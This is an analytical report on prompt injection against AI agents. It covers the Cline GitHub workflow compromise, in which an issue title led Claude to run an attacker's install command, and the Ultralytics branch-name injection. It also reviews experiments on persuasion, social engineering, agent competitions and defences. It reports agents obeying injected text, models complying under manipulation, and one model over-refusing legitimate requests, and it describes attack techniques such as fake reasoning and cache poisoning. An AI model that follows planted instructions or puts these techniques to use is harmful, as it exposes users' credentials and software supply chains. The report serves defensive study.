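Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public bug report or request. On 21 December 2025, they added a workflow, a series of steps that GitHub runs on a temporary machine when a certain event occurs. This workflow started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue, so that Claude could analyse it and reply. The security researcher Adnan Khan soon found a flaw in the workflow, which he explains in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026). It accepted issues from any GitHub user, copied the title into Claude's prompt, and gave Claude several tools, including a shell, the program that runs typed commands.

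Khan wrote an issue title that looked like an error message stating that Claude had to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline but could lead to code in an attacker's copy of the project. The installer, npm, runs any setup script in a package immediately, so Claude could not inspect the commands first.

The temporary machine held little worth stealing apart from a key for using Claude. But it could write to a cache, where GitHub stores files such as downloaded libraries for later runs to reuse. Cline's nightly release workflow used the same cache. An attacker couldn't overwrite the stored files, but GitHub deleted the least recently used ones when the cache exceeded 10 GB. The attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real files, then save altered files under the same names. Before November 2025, GitHub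 deleted old files only once every 24 hours, which made the attack much slower.

The nightly workflow would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing tokens, the credentials for releasing software. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the nightly tokens could publish production versions too.

### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

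Khan tested the first step on his own copy of the project, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran the install command in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He inferred the later steps from Cline's workflow files and from his experience with the same cache technique elsewhere. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and followed up three times without getting a substantive reply. He published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

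By then someone else had apparently used the flaw. Khan noticed that nightly release runs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Cacheract, a tool he had released to demonstrate cache attacks. He thought the triage workflow was the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker had used it.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) found stronger evidence in a public archive of GitHub activity. On 28 January, an account named glthub-actions, with an "l" in place of the first "i", opened an issue on Cline's real project with a title much like Khan's. Khan's test copy was public, so the attacker probably took the idea from there. The script the issue led to no longer exists, and the archive does not show whether Claude ran it. Bargury also dates the theft of the credentials to the minute the issue appeared, which is too early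 if the thief had to wait for a nightly release.

On 10 February, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day, incorrectly, that it had revoked all the old tokens. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, explains that staff had deleted the wrong npm token and then checked a management page that didn't list the exposed one. An unknown person used that exposed token to publish the release on 17 February.

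Rizwan describes how an attacker could have stolen the token but doesn't say that this attacker did it that way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses similarly cautious wording, "reportedly exploited". Prompt injection is the most likely explanation, given the issue and the failed runs, but Cline has confirmed only the use of the exposed token.

The unauthorized release, version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, differed from the previous version only in its version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. It was available for about eight hours and, according to LWN (2026), was downloaded about 4,000 times. The Cline extension for code editors, which has had millions of installs, was unaffected.

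Rizwan says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and posed no security risk, while StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build systems, called it a particularly dangerous payload. Either way, the script could have installed anything, and users avoided worse harm because the attacker chose a mild payload.

### The branch name that attacked Ultralytics

A pull request proposes a change to a project's code. The change comes from a branch, a separate line of work that the contributor names. Ultralytics processed pull requests with an automated workflow that used a GitHub trigger called pull_request_target. This trigger can give a workflow access to a project's secrets even if a stranger opened the pull request.

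William Woodruff of the security firm Trail of Bits (not the Woodruff who tested applications for Semperis) traced the flaw to a single line. *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (Woodruff, 2025) shows that GitHub inserted the branch name into a shell command before the shell read it. The attacker gave a branch a name that contained a command to download and run a script, and the shell ran it. Ultralytics had already received a warning about this kind of flaw in an earlier advisory, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub Actions Script Injection in `ultralytics/actions`*, which describes the same technique in the same set of tools.

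The script stole several credentials, including one for the cache and one for a bot account that helped run the project. The attacker poisoned the cache with altered files, and someone, presumably the attacker using the bot, removed a rule that let only one maintainer start a release. The release workflow loaded the altered files and published a package that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner. The first malicious version was available for more than 12 hours and the second for one hour.

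Ultralytics then made the same mistake Cline would make later. It fixed the immediate flaw but did not revoke an old token for PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker used the token to publish more malicious releases.

### The two attacks step by step

The Cline column below describes the route Khan disclosed, since the actual attacker's route is partly inferred.

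| Step | Cline | Ultralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted field | Title of an issue | Name of a branch |
| Interpreter | Claude, which then used a shell | Shell |
| Privilege at entry | Running commands, using Claude's API key and writing to the cache | Running commands, using bot and PyPI tokens and writing to the cache |
| Escalation | Nightly release loads a poisoned cache | Release loads a poisoned cache |
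| Remedy for the entry | Take away the model's shell | Pass the name as data, or leave it out |
| Remedy for the escalation | Keep strangers' workflows from writing to a cache that releases use | The same |

Both projects used the same GitHub feature to insert the stranger's text, Cline into a prompt and Ultralytics into a command. In Cline's workflow, the title had no effect until a model read it and followed the instructions in it. The model was therefore necessary for the initial break-in, although everything after the first command could have happened without one.

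Khan and Rizwan both write that the individual techniques were not new but were dangerous in combination. Rizwan also calls the combination new. An attack on Ultralytics had already combined most of them, when a stranger's text led to a command, a poisoned cache and a malicious release. In the Cline attack, the new part was using a model to turn the text into a command.

Khan adds that agents give attackers an easier way into build systems that they could previously reach only by contributing code, compromising a maintainer or similar means. The Ultralytics attacker also needed only a GitHub account and a pull request, so getting in was not much easier for Cline's attacker. But agents can expose projects that have no flaw in their shell commands. The account that targeted Cline seems to have looked for both shell-command flaws and exploitable agents. Bargury found that, one day before opening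 the issue at Cline, it had tried to inject commands through branch names in a test project run by the software company New Relic.

### Why quoting repairs the command but not the prompt

Putting quotation marks around the inserted branch name would not have protected Ultralytics, because GitHub inserts the name before the shell reads the command. An attacker can include a closing quotation mark in the name and put a command after it. WordPress's *GitHub Actions Workflow Standards* warns developers about this.

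The fix is to store the name in an environment variable, a labelled value that the shell looks up while it runs the command. If the variable is in quotation marks, the shell treats the whole name as data, whatever characters it contains. According to a reader's comment on LWN (2024), Ultralytics moved its inserted values into variables and removed the branch name, presumably because the workflow didn't need it.

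The same fix does not work on a prompt. In December 2025, before the attack on Cline, the security company Aikido described how attackers could use text in issues and pull requests to take over AI agents in GitHub workflows. One example was a workflow for Google's Gemini CLI that already stored the issue's title and body in environment variables. This kept the shell from running the text as code, but the model still received all of it, including any instructions an attacker had added.

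Google fixed the flaw after Aikido reported it, but CyberScoop quotes Aikido's researcher as saying that Gemini's flaws are "not an isolated case". Aikido said workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub could also be vulnerable if they put untrusted text in prompts and expose powerful credentials. Pillar Security later reported that an attacker could use a public issue to gain full write access to Google's Gemini CLI project. Aikido and Pillar both sell security products, but the workflow files they examined show the same pattern as Cline's.

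Environment variables don't fully protect ordinary code either. Woodruff describes a workflow that safely stores a pull request's title in a variable, but then writes part of it to a file that sets variables for later steps. The programmer protected the shell but forgot that another program would interpret the text in the file. An attacker can therefore write a title that adds an extra line to the file, which makes every later command load the attacker's code.

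A programmer can fix this by controlling what goes into the file. For a prompt, the nearest equivalent is to leave the text out, as Ultralytics apparently did with the branch name, but Cline's agent could not sort issues without reading them.

### Shell access for every GitHub user

Khan advised Cline to restrict the agent to reading files and making the few GitHub requests it needed. Cline removed the agent instead, and promised that any future automation would be read-only and have no shell. Rizwan writes that giving a shell to an LLM that reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

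This comparison holds only because strangers can steer the model. If Claude had reliably ignored instructions in issue titles, giving it a shell would not have given one to visitors. The flaw still seems old, because no careful maintainer would let every visitor run commands on a machine that shares a cache with the release system. Rizwan's remedy is also a familiar restriction on privileges, but it is needed because of a weakness in the model.

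The replacement test gives a similar result. If Cline had used an ordinary script to sort issues by keyword, the script would have treated the title as text and installed nothing. A better version of the trick might have fooled a human maintainer, since maintainers sometimes install code to reproduce a bug, and an address that seems to belong to their own project could reassure them. Khan's title would be less convincing to a person because it is worded as an error from a tool the maintainer has not yet used.

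An agent can still label issues and answer simple questions without a shell, so the flaw passes the repair test for those tasks. An agent that has to run code to reproduce a bug needs a way to execute commands, but the maintainers could run that agent on an isolated machine with no secrets and no access to the release cache. GitHub's ordinary pull_request trigger already handles strangers' code similarly, giving it read-only access to the project and withholding other secrets.

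### Closing the route through the cache

In December 2024, a year before Cline added its workflow, PyPI advised maintainers to avoid shared caches in release builds. After Khan's disclosure, Cline stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials.

GitHub later restricted the cache for everyone. Workflows that outsiders can trigger can no longer write to the main branch's cache by default, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). The announcement names pull_request_target, the trigger in the Ultralytics attack. It doesn't name the trigger for new issues, but it doesn't list it as an exception either, so the rule appears to cover Cline's case too. Affected workflows can still read from the cache, and developers can fill it from a workflow that only trusted people can start. This is a conventional limit on privileges, and it works the same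 way whether the attacker got in through a shell or a model.

The two attacks escalated in similar ways partly because they shared a source. GitGuardian found that the Ultralytics attacker had copied the script from Khan's earlier work on cache poisoning, and Khan suspects that Cline's attacker used his tool. The two incidents are therefore weak evidence of how attackers usually proceed, but they are better evidence that the cache flaw did not depend on how the attacker first gained access.

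A third case, in Google's Angular project, supports this and is closer to Cline's than the Ultralytics case is. The Ultralytics workflow exposed a publishing token directly, so the attacker could have published without touching the cache, whereas Cline's triage workflow held no such token. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes how a branch name could inject a command into a workflow that had read-only access and used no secrets. The cache again offered a way to reach more privileged workflows, though no AI model was involved.

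Cline also replaced its stored npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which the package registry accepts releases from an approved workflow using short-lived credentials. This would have stopped the February release, which depended on an old token. Trusted publishing does not prevent a poisoned build, so projects need to protect the files that go into the build as well as their credentials. Ultralytics was already using trusted publishing when its official workflow published the first malicious packages.

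In 2026 GitHub also announced that version 12 of npm would stop running packages' install scripts by default. This would keep both the hidden commands in Khan's helper package and the script that installed OpenClaw from running. An attacker could still try to persuade a model with shell access to run the commands directly, but the model would then have them in its context and might refuse.

GitHub is also going further to close the entry point that the Ultralytics attacker used. According to its *Securely using pull_request_target*, GitHub will block this trigger by default in public projects from 2 December 2026, unless maintainers have set their own policy. GitHub's list of changes contains no comparable default for agents that read public issues. The read-only cache would not have protected the Claude key in Cline's triage workflow or the old PyPI token at Ultralytics, because both were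 available as soon as the attacker could run a command.

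## Experiments on what deceives people and what deceives models

It has so far been guesswork whether a human assistant would have obeyed the EchoLeak email, or whether a human maintainer would have obeyed the issue title written for Cline's agent. Experiments can replace some of that guesswork with evidence. Researchers have tried human persuasion techniques on models, shown people and agents the same manipulative web pages, and paid crowds to attack agents. But few of these experiments tested people and models on the same task, so most comparisons between the two rely on studies that measured different things.

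### Human persuasion tried on models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, reported that classic persuasion techniques raised how often OpenAI's GPT-4o mini complied with requests it should refuse from 33% to 72%. GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, and one of the requests, to insult the user, does little harm.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger experiment, described in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models for help in making six regulated substances. Their prompts used seven principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team, had described in people, such as deference to authority and loyalty to one's own group. Each persuasive prompt had a control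 of similar length and tone. In one pair, the person asking is either a sister or a woman the listener has never seen before. The team ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It increased in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Getting the model to answer an easier question first raised compliance from 47% to 83%, while flattery and favours each added only 7 points. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Haiku's compliance on one steroid rose from 6% to 66% when a sister replaced the stranger.

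These results support the social-engineering view, but less directly than they seem to. No people took part, so the claim that models respond as people do relies on older research about people. Some of the prompts would also be odd to use on a person. In the authority example, the chemist Marie Curie, who died in 1934, approaches and asks the question. In the scarcity example, a request in computer format includes a countdown to a reboot. The effect of asking an easier question first is also ambiguous, because a person who has said yes once may want to seem consistent, whereas a model with a full answer already in its context may just continue the pattern.

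Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and help their relatives, and from training that rewards politeness. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The researchers chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the 16-point rise is weak evidence about requests that a model firmly refuses. A help desk also faces a different problem from a chatbot asked for a drug recipe, which it should give to nobody. The help desk should reset a password for the right person, so the clerk or model has to judge who is asking.

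### How often employees click

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a trial at UC San Diego Health that gives a human baseline. Between January and October 2023, the hospital system sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, one in each of eight months. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked the link in one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The hospital showed training material to some of those who clicked, and the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the group that got none.

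Failures were spread widely, with 56% of employees who received all eight emails clicking at least once. The average click rate across all the emails was about 12.7%. If clicks had been independent at that rate, about 66% of these employees would have clicked at least once, somewhat more than actually did. Most of the variation came from the emails, so no single rate describes how often people fall for phishing. Researchers could make people look careful or careless by choosing which emails to send.

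The trial did not measure whether the employees would have typed in a password or reset someone else's. The hospital had also set its mail system to let the emails through, so the figures are for people without their usual email filters.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares human phishing rates of about 9% to 20% with failure rates above 97% for some AI email agents. The gap is not decisive, because the experimenters chose developer instructions intended to make these agents fail, while nobody gave the human employees instructions designed to make them click.

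### The same web pages for people and agents

Two experiments from 2025 gave people and models the same manipulations. Both used dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid plan. *SusBench* (2025) added dark patterns to 55 real websites and gave shopping tasks to 29 people and five agents, which ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the best agent avoided 68.3%. With so few people, a gap of less than one percentage point isn't evidence of a difference. The participants were mostly young and shopped online every week, so older or less practised users might have done worse.

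*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 16 deceptive designs on 22 people and six agents, using mock websites. Each person faced eight of the designs alone, so about 11 people tried each one that way. People and agents resisted false urgency and attempts to shame them. Both often failed when the page hid information or ticked a box in advance. Only 20% of people found the hidden information, and 33% dealt with the ticked box.

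However, people and agents failed for different reasons. People skimmed the page or assumed that the demand was normal. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 mentioned the ticked box in their reasoning but left it ticked. When a site added an extra item to the shopping cart, 70% of people corrected it, whereas Claude 3.7 mentioned the duplicate and checked out anyway. An input can therefore pass the transfer test even though people and models need different remedies. A warning about ticked boxes might help a hurried shopper, but it would only repeat what these agents had already written in their reasoning.

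Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and a shop's sales tricks are very different from an impostor's request for a password.

### Impostors in conversation with agents

He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, tested attacks closer to the calls that Clorox's help desk received. They simulated more than 30 applications, including payments, messages and a password manager, and had an AI agent manage them for a user. GPT-5.4 played the attacker. It messaged the agent as someone the user might trust, asked for a small sum, and worked up to larger ones. It could not alter the agent's instructions or tools, so it had to persuade the agent to take each action. An attack succeeded if the agent sent money or gave away sensitive information. The team based its 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, on documented frauds and the advice of anti-fraud specialists.

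On the Chinese tasks, the attacks' success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small model. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was 35.0%. On the English tasks, which left out GPT-6, rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. Methods that con artists use on people therefore work on many current agents, though how well depends on the model and the language. Against GPT-5.4, for example, 18.1% of the attacks succeeded in Chinese and 43.1% in English.

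The agents seldom checked the attacker's claims. None verified even a third of the suspicious points, and attacks succeeded much more often when the team closed the channels agents could have used to check those claims. GPT-5.4's low attack success rate in Chinese was partly due to general caution, since it also refused 45% of legitimate requests. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents that recognized a message as manipulation but checked the story by asking the account that might have been compromised. A thief in control of that account would have given the same answer. Meta's assistant made a similar mistake when it sent its code to a mailbox the attackers had named.

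He and colleagues then repeated the attacks with commands added to the conversation, such as one telling the agent to ignore its safety rules. The success rate rose for eight of the 11 models and fell for three. It rose from 16.9% to 42.5% against GPT-6 and from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4, but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Opus 4.6.

He and colleagues conclude that resistance to social engineering and resistance to injected commands are independent abilities. Their figures suggest that this is too strong, because the success rates of the two sets of attacks have a correlation of about 0.65 across the 11 models. Some of that correlation is expected, since the second set contains the same con as the first. The opposite effects of adding a crude command to the con are more informative. The command seems to have given the con away to Opus 4.6, as it might to a clerk who hears a caller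 say "ignore your rules". It made the con more than twice as effective against GPT-6, which would be strange in a person.

SEA had no human group, used one model for every attacker, and based each rate on about 160 tasks. Differences of a few points between models could easily be chance, but the changes for GPT-6 and Opus 4.6 are too large for that.

### Inputs that only a model would obey

Some inputs that deceive models have no obvious counterpart in human fraud. One is a string of meaningless characters. An algorithm starts with arbitrary text, changes one piece at a time, and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer. Another is hidden text, including characters that the screen doesn't display. A third is a large image with words hidden in it. Software often shrinks images before a model receives them, and an attacker can choose the pixels so that the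 words are legible only in the smaller copy.

Of these, only the meaningless string clearly fails the transfer test. The invisible text or the words in the image may contain an ordinary lie that would also fool a person who could read it. Hiding the words mainly keeps anyone supervising the agent from noticing the attack.

It is unclear how well any of the three works on the models of late 2026. Developers can train models against known strings and strip out invisible characters, so success rates from early demonstrations are a poor guide. But text that no person could read can still steer a current product. In August 2026, encrypted instructions made Grok leak users' chats, and in October, Manus ran disguised code. Neither demonstration shows how often such attacks succeed.

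### What worked in public competitions

Better figures for text that imitates the format of a model's own context come from a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with government institutes and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The attacker wrote text for one place that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. An attempt usually succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

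The most successful of 27 strategies, which worked in 4.3% of attempts, was to write fake reasoning as if the model had already thought the matter through and decided to act. A person who read someone else's thoughts in an email would not mistake them for their own. But telling the agent to stop thinking critically worked almost as often (4.1%), as did promising rewards or threatening punishment (4.0%). People have long used bribes and threats on one another, although one of these threats, a penalty of 30 tokens, would apply only to a model.

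The differences between these rates are small enough that they could be due to chance. Attempts averaged about four strategies each, and language models did most of the labelling. The figures therefore don't show that tricks aimed at machines work better than pressure. They also give only weak support to OpenAI's observation that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, since fake reasoning did at least as well.

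Stronger evidence for a weakness peculiar to models comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who tried 2,679 successful attacks on other models. Fake formatting, fake messages and ready-made tool calls worked best, succeeding about 30% of the time. A single participant submitted all 63 attacks that used one template, which says the model is inside a simulation and gives it a fake control panel. With minor changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Few help-desk workers would be likely to reset a password because a ticket said they were in a simulation. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, so models trained separately by different developers still share some weaknesses.

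An earlier competition had a similar success rate per attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month in March and April 2025 when almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, compared with 8,648 of 271,588 (3.2%) in the later competition. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, but a session could include several attempts, so comparing this figure with the later competition's single-digit rates would exaggerate any improvement in agents' security. The per-attempt rates aren't a fair measure of progress either, because the later competition used different models, allowed only indirect attacks and usually required the attacker to hide the result.

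In the 2025 competition, direct attacks, typed into the chat, succeeded in only 5.7% of sessions. The gap between direct and indirect attacks was wider for prohibited actions, such as an unauthorized purchase, with success rates of 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. A comparison with clerks would suggest the reverse, since a clerk should be at least as wary of an order in a stranger's letter as of a request from the customer he is serving. The result fits the view that models have trouble identifying the source of the text they process, although the scenarios for the two kinds of attack were not matched.

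In the later competition, attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for a single exchange. But real attackers can keep trying. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker can expect one success in about 200 attempts, and successes in the competition came at a roughly steady rate. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held further rounds, the latest in August 2026.

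The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 is lower than the 1.8% of hospital staff who clicked the link in the least effective phishing email, but this doesn't show that Opus is harder to fool than hospital staff. The competition counted every failed draft of an attack, whereas the hospital sent finished emails. Clicking a link is also a much smaller error than carrying out a harmful action and concealing it.

### A direct comparison of human and AI support staff

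No published experiment appears to have given human and AI support agents the same requests. To run one, researchers could build a simulated help desk with a tool for resetting passwords and a written policy that forbids a reset without proof of identity. Working support staff and several current models would receive the same tickets, customer records and policy. The software would carry out any reset they chose, because a check that blocked improper resets would hide their mistakes. The staff would know they were in a study but learn only afterwards that it was about fraud.

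Each fraudulent ticket would ask for a forbidden reset and would exist in four versions:

- a bare request;
- the request with a false story, such as a manager's approval;
- the request with text aimed at a model, such as fake reasoning;
- the request with both.

All the text would be visible, to rule out any effect from hidden words. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) has useful rules for writing the stories, which allow invented approvals, policies and deadlines but ban encoded text and anything that addresses the AI as a model. The word "assistant" has to appear in harmless emails as well as attacks, so that it doesn't give the attacks away. Most of the tickets should be genuine, and the researchers should count how many of those each participant refuses, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look secure.

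The main outcome would be whether the forbidden reset took place, according to the software's log. The main comparison would be how much more the story, or the text aimed at models, raises models' error rate than people's. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of δ between the two increases at the 5% significance level, each version needs about n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × Σp(1 − p) / δ² tickets for people and the same number for models, where the sum runs over the four error rates p. If the story raises people's errors from 10% to 20% and models' from 10% to 30%, then δ is 0.1, the sum is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.55, and n is about 580.

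About 580 workers could each handle one ticket of each version, mixed in random order with genuine tickets and with a different story each time. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many workers. Because the hospital's results varied so much from one email to another, the researchers would also need many stories, perhaps 100, and about six workers would see each version of a story. Running one model on the same ticket 100 times is easy, but researchers would learn little from it about other tickets or other models.

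| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Bare requests succeed about as often as the other versions, with people and models alike | Missing checks, because deception adds nothing |
| The story raises errors by similar amounts in people and models, and text aimed at models adds little | Social engineering |
| Text aimed at models raises their errors but not people's | A new class of flaw |
| The story works on both, and text aimed at models adds more errors for models only | Part of each, in proportion to the two increases |

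A cheaper study could reuse existing attacks by giving human assistants the emails that succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the competition and measuring how many people took the harmful action. If 5% did, compared with the emails' success rate of at least 44% against every other model, then people don't share whatever weakness the models have in common. A rate of 40% would strongly support the social-engineering view.

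This test would favour people, because the attackers had refined their messages on models, so the researchers should also give models phishing emails that have worked on employees. The hospital's would be hard to obtain, since its contract with the training company prevents Ho and colleagues from publishing them.

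## Whether known security remedies remove the flaw

About one in 200 attacks succeeded even against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition, so a company can't rely on a model's resistance alone. Programmers have a very effective remedy for SQL injection, which looks like a similar flaw. The result of the repair test depends on whether that remedy, or any other that predates LLMs, protects agents without stopping them from doing their jobs.

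### A surname and a CV

David C argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads programmers to expect a fix that works equally well. A recruitment site that uses both a database and a model can illustrate the difference between the two attacks.

Suppose the site has a search box for surnames, and the program pastes whatever the visitor types into a query. A search for Smith produces this:

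`SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early, and the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every applicant. With a parameterized query, the program sends `SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE surname = ?` and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the question mark. The value can't change what the query does. The database looks for an applicant whose surname is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

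The site also asks a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. As in David C's example, one applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve him for interview. The developer can put the CV between tags, but the model predicts each token from everything before it, including the tags, so the applicant's instruction can affect the result in the same way as the developer's. The prompt has no equivalent of the question mark. The developer also cannot stop the CV from influencing the output, because the score is supposed to depend on it.

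David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler with capabilities, but David C thinks there may never be such a repair for LLMs, so he says designers should assume that an attacker can confuse the model and should limit the consequences. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may, he suggests, be a poor use for an LLM.

Someone who regards prompt injection as social engineering could reply that human recruiters don't have bound parameters either. A recruiter reads her manager's instructions and the applicant's CV with the same brain, and usually keeps them apart. David C's argument shows that nobody can currently guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often models will fail. It does distinguish prompt injection from SQL injection, where programmers can guarantee protection with almost no effort.

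Even that guarantee took years to have much effect. David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and the peak of the attacks to around 2010. He writes that websites now rarely have the flaw. However, one of the ServiceNow flaws reported in August 2026 was an SQL injection. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies add LLMs to most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

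### Whistling into the telephone

*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares LLMs to AT&T's telephone network in the 1960s, which sent control signals as tones along the same path as callers' voices. A hacker named John Draper noticed that a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce one of these tones, at 2,600 Hz. Anyone who knew the trick could make free calls from a pay phone. AT&T changed some tones, made others more complicated and tried to keep them secret, but people kept finding new tricks. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 moved the control signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer had any effect.

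CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, drew the same comparison. The comparison supports the view that the flaw is old, since telephone engineers struggled with control signals mixed into content decades before LLMs. But separating the two worked for them because a telephone switch doesn't need to understand what callers are saying, whereas an agent that answers email has to understand the email. Schneier considers it one of an LLM's most useful features that data can influence its behaviour. He doubts that anyone can separate data from control in an LLM as the telephone companies did, though he thinks a researcher may someday find a way.

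CERT.at also notes that people put processing instructions in data fields meant for content. A customer might write "leave with neighbour" in the address line of an order. A courier can follow that instruction but would ignore one to deliver all the other parcels in the van to the same house. Companies want agents to have the same judgement. Strictly separating the channels for instructions and data would remove the need for this judgement, but would also prevent agents from using it.

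### Twelve defences against persistent attackers

Developers have built defences to help models recognize or resist injections, much as AT&T tried to disguise its tones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had typically tested them against fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not designed for that defence.

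Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Each attack repeatedly proposed some text, measured how close it came to succeeding, and used the result to improve the next attempt. Three of the attacks were automated, and for the fourth the team held an online competition with over 500 participants. The table shows how the defences performed against the automated attacks.

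| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark trusted text, repeat the user's request or add protective wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% of attacks succeeded against each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
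| A hidden test that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% against MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. But on a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

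These rates measure whether a determined attacker can eventually defeat a defence, so they aren't comparable with Gray Swan's rates per attempt. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had ample computing power, and their search had access to a filter's confidence in each decision. Someone who emails a company's assistant would usually get much less feedback. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, which gives the company a chance to notice them. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were designed mainly for jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model, so their failure is weaker evidence about attacks through emails and CVs.

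The successful attacks included ordinary lies and text aimed at machines. One that got past the Protect AI filter claimed that company policy required deleting a file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting, which an employee might also believe. Those that succeeded against StruQ often imitated messages from the system's developer, which works only if the reader mistakes the attacker's text for the developer's.

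Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But all 12 defences depend on a model's response to the attacker's text, so they have the same weakness as the agent they protect. None of them limits what the agent can do once an attack succeeds.

### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some injections will fool the model. Its rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. The paper describes six ways to build an agent that follows this rule.

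| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to pick the wrong item on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads any outside data | Change the content of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
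| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt the values the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Corrupt the data the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its final answer | Influence the step that happens before the removal |

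"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests the map-reduce or dual LLM pattern for a site that scores CVs. A separate model could read each CV and return only a number. An applicant who hid an instruction in his CV might still raise his own score, as he could by inventing a degree, but he couldn't lower anyone else's or make the site send him the other CVs.

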